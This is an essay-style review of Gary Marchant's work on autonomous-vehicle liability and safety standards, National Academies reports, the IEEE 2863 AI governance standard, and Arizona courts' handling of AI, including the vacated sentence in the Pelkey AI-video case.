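Marchant has written about liability for self-driving cars since well before people could ride in one commercially. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) starts from a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which drivers were the main cause of 5,096 and vehicle faults of only 130. Self-driving cars should therefore have far fewer crashes, but the manufacturer will probably be liable for most of those that remain.

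In court, a self-driving car is usually compared with a slightly better version of the same car, so showing that it is safer than a human driver will not help the manufacturer much. After a crash, an expert can almost always name a small software change that would have prevented it, and the cost of that change looks trivial beside a death. Marchant and Lindor feared that liability could therefore deter companies from making a product that would save lives overall.

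Marchant returned to the subject in 2020 in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, written with the computer scientist Rida Bazzi. The paper drew on psychology and past verdicts to predict how juries would behave. Jurors tend to fear unfamiliar technology. They are especially harsh on a safety product that injures someone, and they resent companies that weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion after a fuel-tank fire, because the company had rejected a safer design that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. About $4.8 billion of this was punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish especially blameworthy conduct.

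The article leans toward the manufacturers' worries, but one of its opening examples shows why liability is useful. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark road in Tempe with her bicycle. The car's sensors had reportedly detected her six seconds earlier, in time to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. It seems reasonable to hold Uber to what its own car could have done, even though a human driver might well have hit her too. Marchant and Bazzi recognized this, and they rejected a ban on all such liability suits as too radical because it would leave victims without compensation and companies without a reason to be careful. They preferred to give juries safety standards to judge by.

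### "Swords and Shields"

Marchant developed that idea in *Swords and Shields*. By then he could cite insurance data on 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. He could also point to actual standards:

- UL 4600 requires a written "safety case", in which the manufacturer lists the hazards, argues that the vehicle handles them and supplies the evidence.
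- ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise even when every part is working properly.
- IEEE 2846 sets the minimum assumptions that a car's software must make about how other road users may behave.

Marchant says five major standards fit together like a jigsaw puzzle, but the other two he describes add little so far. One, from the engineering society SAE, mainly defines terms. SAE was still working on the other, a set of measures for testing.

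He proposes that complying with such standards should partly shield a manufacturer from liability, and that failing to comply should strengthen the injured person's case. This largely follows existing law. Courts in most states let juries consider a private standard as evidence of reasonable care, but do not treat it as conclusive for either side. Compliance offers more protection against punitive damages, which require something like reckless disregard for safety. Courts applying Georgia law, for example, generally refuse them when a manufacturer has followed the relevant regulations and industry standards. Marchant wants courts to give standards real weight in driverless-car cases, and state legislatures to confirm this by statute.

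Marchant writes only of "a strong defense", but Ronen Avraham, a legal scholar who reviewed the article in February 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, states the rule more sharply. In his summary, compliance is presumptive evidence of due care and non-compliance is presumptive evidence of fault, though both presumptions are rebuttable, and compliance should "almost always block punitive damages".

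Suppose a driverless taxi is passing roadworks at dusk when a worker steps out from behind a parked truck. The taxi brakes too late and kills him. His family sues the manufacturer for negligence and defective design, and asks for compensation and punitive damages.

If the manufacturer complied with the standards, it can show the jury a safety case that lists roadworks as a hazard and reports how the car performed in tests. The jury may take this as evidence of reasonable care. The family can still win compensation by showing that the standard was out of date, that it did not cover people hidden behind vehicles, or that a feasible design change would have saved him. Punitive damages would be much harder to win, since a company that followed the best available guidance is unlikely to look reckless. The family would need further evidence, such as emails in which engineers reported this fault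 and managers refused to fix it. Courts have allowed punitive damages against compliant manufacturers that knew of a remaining danger and neither removed it nor warned of it.

If the manufacturer ignored the standards, the family's lawyer can argue that experts had agreed on sensible precautions and the company failed to take them. The jury may infer from this that the company was negligent or the car defective, but it doesn't have to. The company can reply that its own methods were better, or that complying would not have saved the man. If the jury rejects these arguments, the company must pay compensation, and its refusal to comply also strengthens the case for punitive damages.

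The result may depend on the state. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2023 that a manufacturer cannot use compliance with industry standards as a defense to strict liability, which concerns whether the product was defective rather than whether its maker was careful. A compliant company could still use that evidence there against a negligence claim.

The lawyer's best argument against the second company would be that its competitors had all complied. But when Marchant wrote, no manufacturer of driverless cars had publicly committed to any of these standards, even though their experts had helped to write them. He hopes that the shield will persuade companies to commit. Yet courts give less weight to a standard that an industry has not widely adopted, so the first company to commit would get the weakest protection. It would also give future plaintiffs a list of promises to check its conduct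 against. Marchant asks how widely companies must adopt a standard before it counts, but leaves the question open.

Avraham also worries that car companies could push for weak standards and then use compliance to defend themselves against liability. Marchant quotes a similar complaint from 1965 by Harry Philo, a plaintiffs' lawyer, who wrote that such codes represent "industry's attempt to maintain and maximize profits", although Philo thought them useful to both sides in court. Marchant, who chairs an IEEE standards group, answers that the committees are open to academics, officials and campaigners and generally work by consensus. He adds that if a standard still favors industry, the injured person's lawyer can tell the jury so. This last answer is unconvincing, because jurors would have to judge the quality of a technical standard when their lack of technical knowledge was the reason for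 relying on standards.

Avraham had earlier proposed a more ambitious scheme for medicine. Private bodies would write treatment guidelines, doctors who followed them would be immune from malpractice suits, and the bodies would be liable for bad guidelines. He thinks giving full immunity to large car companies would be riskier because they influence the standards they follow, so he sees sense in Marchant's partial shield. But he suggests that standards with this much legal weight may need outside evaluation before they take effect, and perhaps some liability for those who write seriously flawed ones.

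Courts may not give standards so much weight. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms. They found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. They expect courts to be especially cautious about AI standards, because committees are writing them before engineers have settled on common practices or learned much from accidents. They think such standards will mostly serve as evidence that expert witnesses use.

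This fits Marchant's account of existing law, and he asks for only a partial shield. But it counts against his hope that the shield will be attractive enough to change what companies do. Protection from punitive damages is the most likely to work, since precedent supports him there and manufacturers fear these awards most. A company would still have to prove that it had complied, and when Marchant wrote, nobody offered independent certification for any of the driverless-car standards.

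## Advising the National Academies, a standards body and the courts

Marchant has also helped write standards and official advice, always as part of a group. He has served on seven committees of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the US government. The National Academies recruit outside experts to answer a set question, generally exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, and send the draft report to independent reviewers. The finished report represents the position of the National Academies rather than Marchant's personal views.

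Marchant gives these dates for his service:

| Subject | Role | Served | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State vehicle-emission standards | Member | 2004–2006 | 2006 |
| Toxicogenomics (how chemicals affect gene activity) | Member | 2005–2007 | 2007 |
| Solid-state lighting, such as LEDs | Member | 2011–2013 | 2013 |
| Fuel use of medium and heavy vehicles | Member | 2013–2020 | 2014, 2020 |
| Human genome editing | Member | 2015–2017 | 2017 |
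| Fuel economy of cars and light trucks | Chair | 2017–2021 | 2021 |
| ARPA-E, the energy research agency | Chair | from August 2024 | 2026 |

Five of the seven dealt with vehicles or energy, and none had AI as its subject.

### Human genome editing

Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in the genome. Patients don't pass edits to their blood cells on to their children, but a person who develops from an edited egg, sperm or early embryo can pass the change on.

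In *Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics, and Governance* (2017), the committee treated the two cases differently. It thought that the existing rules for gene therapy could handle edits that end with the patient, provided that doctors used them for now only against disease and disability and not to enhance healthy people. Heritable editing needed much more research. After that, the committee would allow clinical trials, but only under these conditions:

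- The parents have no reasonable alternative.
- The aim is to prevent a serious disease or condition.
- Researchers edit only genes that convincingly cause that disease or strongly predispose people to it.
- They change those genes only to versions that are already common in the population and go with ordinary health.
- Credible data exist on the risks and likely benefits.
- Regulators supervise the trial closely, and researchers plan to follow the health of later generations while respecting their autonomy.
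- The work is as open as patients' privacy permits, and the public takes part in regular reassessment.
- Reliable safeguards prevent the technique from spreading to other uses.

Few couples would qualify, because most people who risk passing on a genetic disease can have embryos tested and use an unaffected one. Testing doesn't help when, for example, both parents have cystic fibrosis, because every embryo will inherit it.

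Critics such as the Center for Genetics and Society, a California group that opposes heritable editing, objected that the committee had moved toward allowing a practice that most countries wanted prohibited. An international summit in December 2015 had called it irresponsible to proceed without "broad societal consensus". The committee asked for public participation but did not make consensus a condition. Critics also doubted that the limits would hold, since the committee left "serious disease" and "reasonable alternatives" undefined. It did so deliberately because it expected different societies to interpret them differently. Marchant had criticized European law for relying on an undefined precautionary principle, and the same criticism applies to these terms, although several of the committee's other conditions are quite specific.

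The first known attempt to produce children from edited embryos met few of the 2017 conditions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The embryos had no genetic disease to prevent, the parents had safer ways to avoid infecting a child, and the edits did not reproduce the natural gene variant that protects some people from HIV. He Jiankui had worked largely in secret, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2020 an international commission convened by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. The 2017 conditions had no direct effect in the United States, because Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials since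 late 2015.

### Fuel economy from 2025 to 2035

The committee on cars and light trucks that Marchant chaired reported in 2021. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, also sets the average miles per gallon that each manufacturer's new vehicles must reach, and Congress wanted advice on what technology would make possible. The committee concluded that the decade from 2025 could bring the most fundamental change in the history of the automobile. It expected electric cars to become about as cheap to buy as gasoline ones between 2025 and 2030, but it also expected manufacturers to keep selling and improving gasoline engines and hybrids.

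The law did not fit this forecast. A statute forbids NHTSA to consider the fuel economy of electric cars when it decides how strict a standard should be, but manufacturers can count those cars toward compliance. A company that sells many electric cars can therefore meet the standard easily and has less reason to improve its gasoline models. The committee recommended that Congress delete the prohibition. If Congress did not, the committee wanted the Department of Transportation to build the expected market share of zero-emission vehicles into the formula for the standards. The committee also recommended paying subsidies for electric cars at the point of sale, with attention to buyers' incomes.

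Congress followed the advice on subsidies for a while. From January 2024, buyers below an income limit could transfer their tax credit to the dealer for an immediate discount, but Congress ended the credit for cars bought after September 2025. Congress did not repeal the prohibition. In June 2024 NHTSA adopted standards that would reach about 50.4 miles per gallon for the 2031 model year. A year later, under the Trump administration, the agency decided that its earlier standards were unlawful because it had taken electric cars into account in setting them, and in December 2025 it proposed about 34.5 miles per gallon for 2031. Congress had already cut the fines for missing the standards to zero.

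This is a clear example of the pacing problem, because the statute predates a mass market in electric cars. It also shows a limit of soft law, since a private standard can fill a gap where no rule exists but cannot remove a prohibition that Congress has enacted.

### The evaluation of ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency within the Department of Energy that funds risky, potentially high-payoff research. Congress asked for an evaluation of the agency in the Energy Act of 2020, and Marchant's committee published it in August 2026. According to Lowry's *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (2026), the committee urged Congress to keep funding the agency reliably. It also recommended raising the annual budget of SCALEUP, which helps past grant winners bring their technology to market, from roughly $40 million to $120 million, on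 top of the agency's existing budget. Companies at that stage have few other sources of money.

The committee found that companies that won ARPA-E awards later obtained more patents and more investment than companies that applied and were rejected. Rejected applicants are a better comparison than companies in general, but the difference does not prove that the money caused the success, because the agency tries to pick the most promising proposals. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* puts further private equity investment in the winning companies at $15.2 billion. The agency's annual budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million.

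The evaluators had some ties to ARPA-E. A 2007 National Academies report had helped create the agency, and the Department of Energy paid for the new study. The committee still found fault with the agency. Its program directors choose projects largely at their own discretion and serve limited terms, which should favor bold choices. But over time ARPA-E has hired more people late in their careers or from national laboratories, and fewer whose experience is only in industry. A large majority of directors have never worked at a startup. The committee recommended that the agency adopt a deliberate hiring strategy, use performance measures that reward risk, and publish more of what it learned from projects that missed their goals.

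### A standard for governing AI

Since May 2020 Marchant has chaired a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes technical standards. The group, P2863, wrote a recommended practice on how organizations should govern AI. IEEE (2026) lists the result, IEEE 2863-2026, as an active standard that its standards board approved on June 4, 2026. Resellers now offer the text as IEEE P2863, still labeled an approved draft.

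The document is for the governing body of any organization that develops or uses AI, such as a company's board of directors. It contains principles for the board to weigh, processes for putting them into practice, and case studies that apply the processes to particular uses of AI. IEEE's original project description listed safety, transparency, accountability, responsibility and reducing bias as criteria, and included auditing, training and compliance among the steps. Some case studies deal with conflicts between principles. For example, a company may be unable to explain a security system fully to the public without helping people defeat it.

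The emphasis on processes addresses a weakness that Marchant and Gutierrez had found in most early soft law for AI, which stated principles without any means of carrying them out. But a recommended practice is not binding on organizations, and much of it leaves the decision to the board. A court could use it as evidence of what a careful company does, though it would be less precise than an engineering test.

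The timing does not fit well with the argument that private bodies move faster than governments. IEEE approved the project in February 2020, so the work took more than six years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, although many of its duties apply later. Private standards need not take so long. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI within organizations, in December 2023.

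### Arizona's judges and AI

Marchant also teaches judges about new technology, and in December 2023 he led or helped to lead an Arizona summit on AI in law and the courts. In 2024 the Arizona Supreme Court set up a Steering Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts, chaired by Chief Justice Robert Brutinel, and appointed Marchant to it until the end of 2026 (Arizona Supreme Court, 2024). The court's *Arizona Steering Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts* describes the committee's task as helping courts adopt AI in an organized way, with attention to ethics, confidential information and bias. In 2024 Marchant also joined a national consortium on AI policy for courts.

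In November 2024 the committee issued guidance for lawyers and judges. Arizona Supreme Court's *Generative AI* (2024) notes that generative AI tools quickly produce work that may appear thorough and competent. While preparing the guidance, the members noticed that lawyers had a duty to keep up with the benefits and risks of technology, but judges only "appear to have the same duty". The committee petitioned the Supreme Court to make judges' duty explicit. Nobody commented on the petition, and the court agreed to it in August 2025. Since January 1, 2026, a judge's duty of competence has included knowledge of relevant technology, under a comment in the state's code of judicial conduct. Arizona appears to be the first state to write this into its judicial code, according to Esquire Solutions' *AI Drives Arizona's First-in-Nation Judicial Tech Competence Rule*.

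Soft law thus became something firmer in less than a year. The comment is general, however. It covers judges' need to understand technology but not what they should do when a family brings an AI-made video to court, as one had done a few months before the change.

### The Christopher Pelkey video

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an unarmed 37-year-old army veteran, during a road-rage confrontation at a stoplight in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing on May 1, 2025, ten people spoke for Pelkey and nearly 50 sent letters (Martinson, 2025, *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*). Then Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-made likeness of him addressed the court.

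Wales had kept a list for two years of what she would say at the sentencing, but she got stuck when she sat down to write her statement. She told Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, that she could easily imagine what her brother, Pelkey, would say. She wrote a script for him, and her husband helped make the video. Pelkey's likeness first explained that AI had recreated it from his picture and voice. In the script, Pelkey told Horcasitas that the two of them could probably have been friends in another life, and that he believed in forgiveness.

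Judge Todd Lang said that he "loved that AI" and that the forgiveness felt genuine to him. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defense for seven.

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, filed notice of an appeal within hours. He told Michigan Public (2025) that victims have an "unfettered right" to speak at sentencing, but he questioned how far the judge had relied on the video. He complained to Good Morning America that nobody had warned him about the video, and that the judge had seen a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey than the man he blamed for starting the confrontation. Lawyers for the family answered in court papers that Arizona law does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance. Lamm had not objected during the hearing, which made the appeal harder to win.

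Marchant told the Associated Press that he understood why the family had made the video, but he warned that it could encourage others to bring AI-generated material into court. He said judges and lawyers were worried about deepfakes because anyone can make one on a phone and people are used to believing what they see.

The Pelkey video included a statement that it was artificial, and the family showed it only after the verdict, so it was not a deepfake in the usual sense. A case closer to Marchant's warning arose that September in Alameda County, California, where a judge threw out a civil suit after finding that a videotaped witness statement was fake (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). Lang's response to the Pelkey video supports Marchant's point about belief in another way, because he knew that a computer had produced the speech and still treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own.

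The Arizona Court of Appeals saw the same danger. On September 30, 2026, three judges upheld the conviction but threw out the manslaughter sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) quotes their opinion. The judges found the video unreliable because it presented what the sister imagined as if her brother were saying it. They wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between a family's belief and the victim's own voice, and that "no disclaimer could cure that error". They accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video.

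The weakest part of the ruling is its account of how the video affected the sentence. The likeness spoke of forgiveness and asked for no particular punishment, while family members had asked for the maximum, so any effect might have been expected to help Horcasitas. Prosecutors argued that Lang had not considered the video in choosing the sentence. The appeals judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how it had influenced him, but they had "no question it played a role". Their best explanation of how it could have hurt Horcasitas is that a likable, forgiving victim can make the crime seem worse. His appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, also argued that he had no real chance to rebut the statements, according to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News.

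No Arizona case had dealt with such a video before, and because the court published its opinion, trial judges in the state must now follow it. The rule applies only to likenesses of victims speaking invented words, and it gives judges no method for detecting a fake that somebody passes off as real. Families may still say the same things in person. No date had been set for the new sentencing by early October, but Wales told the news site 404 Media that she was ready to read the words herself.
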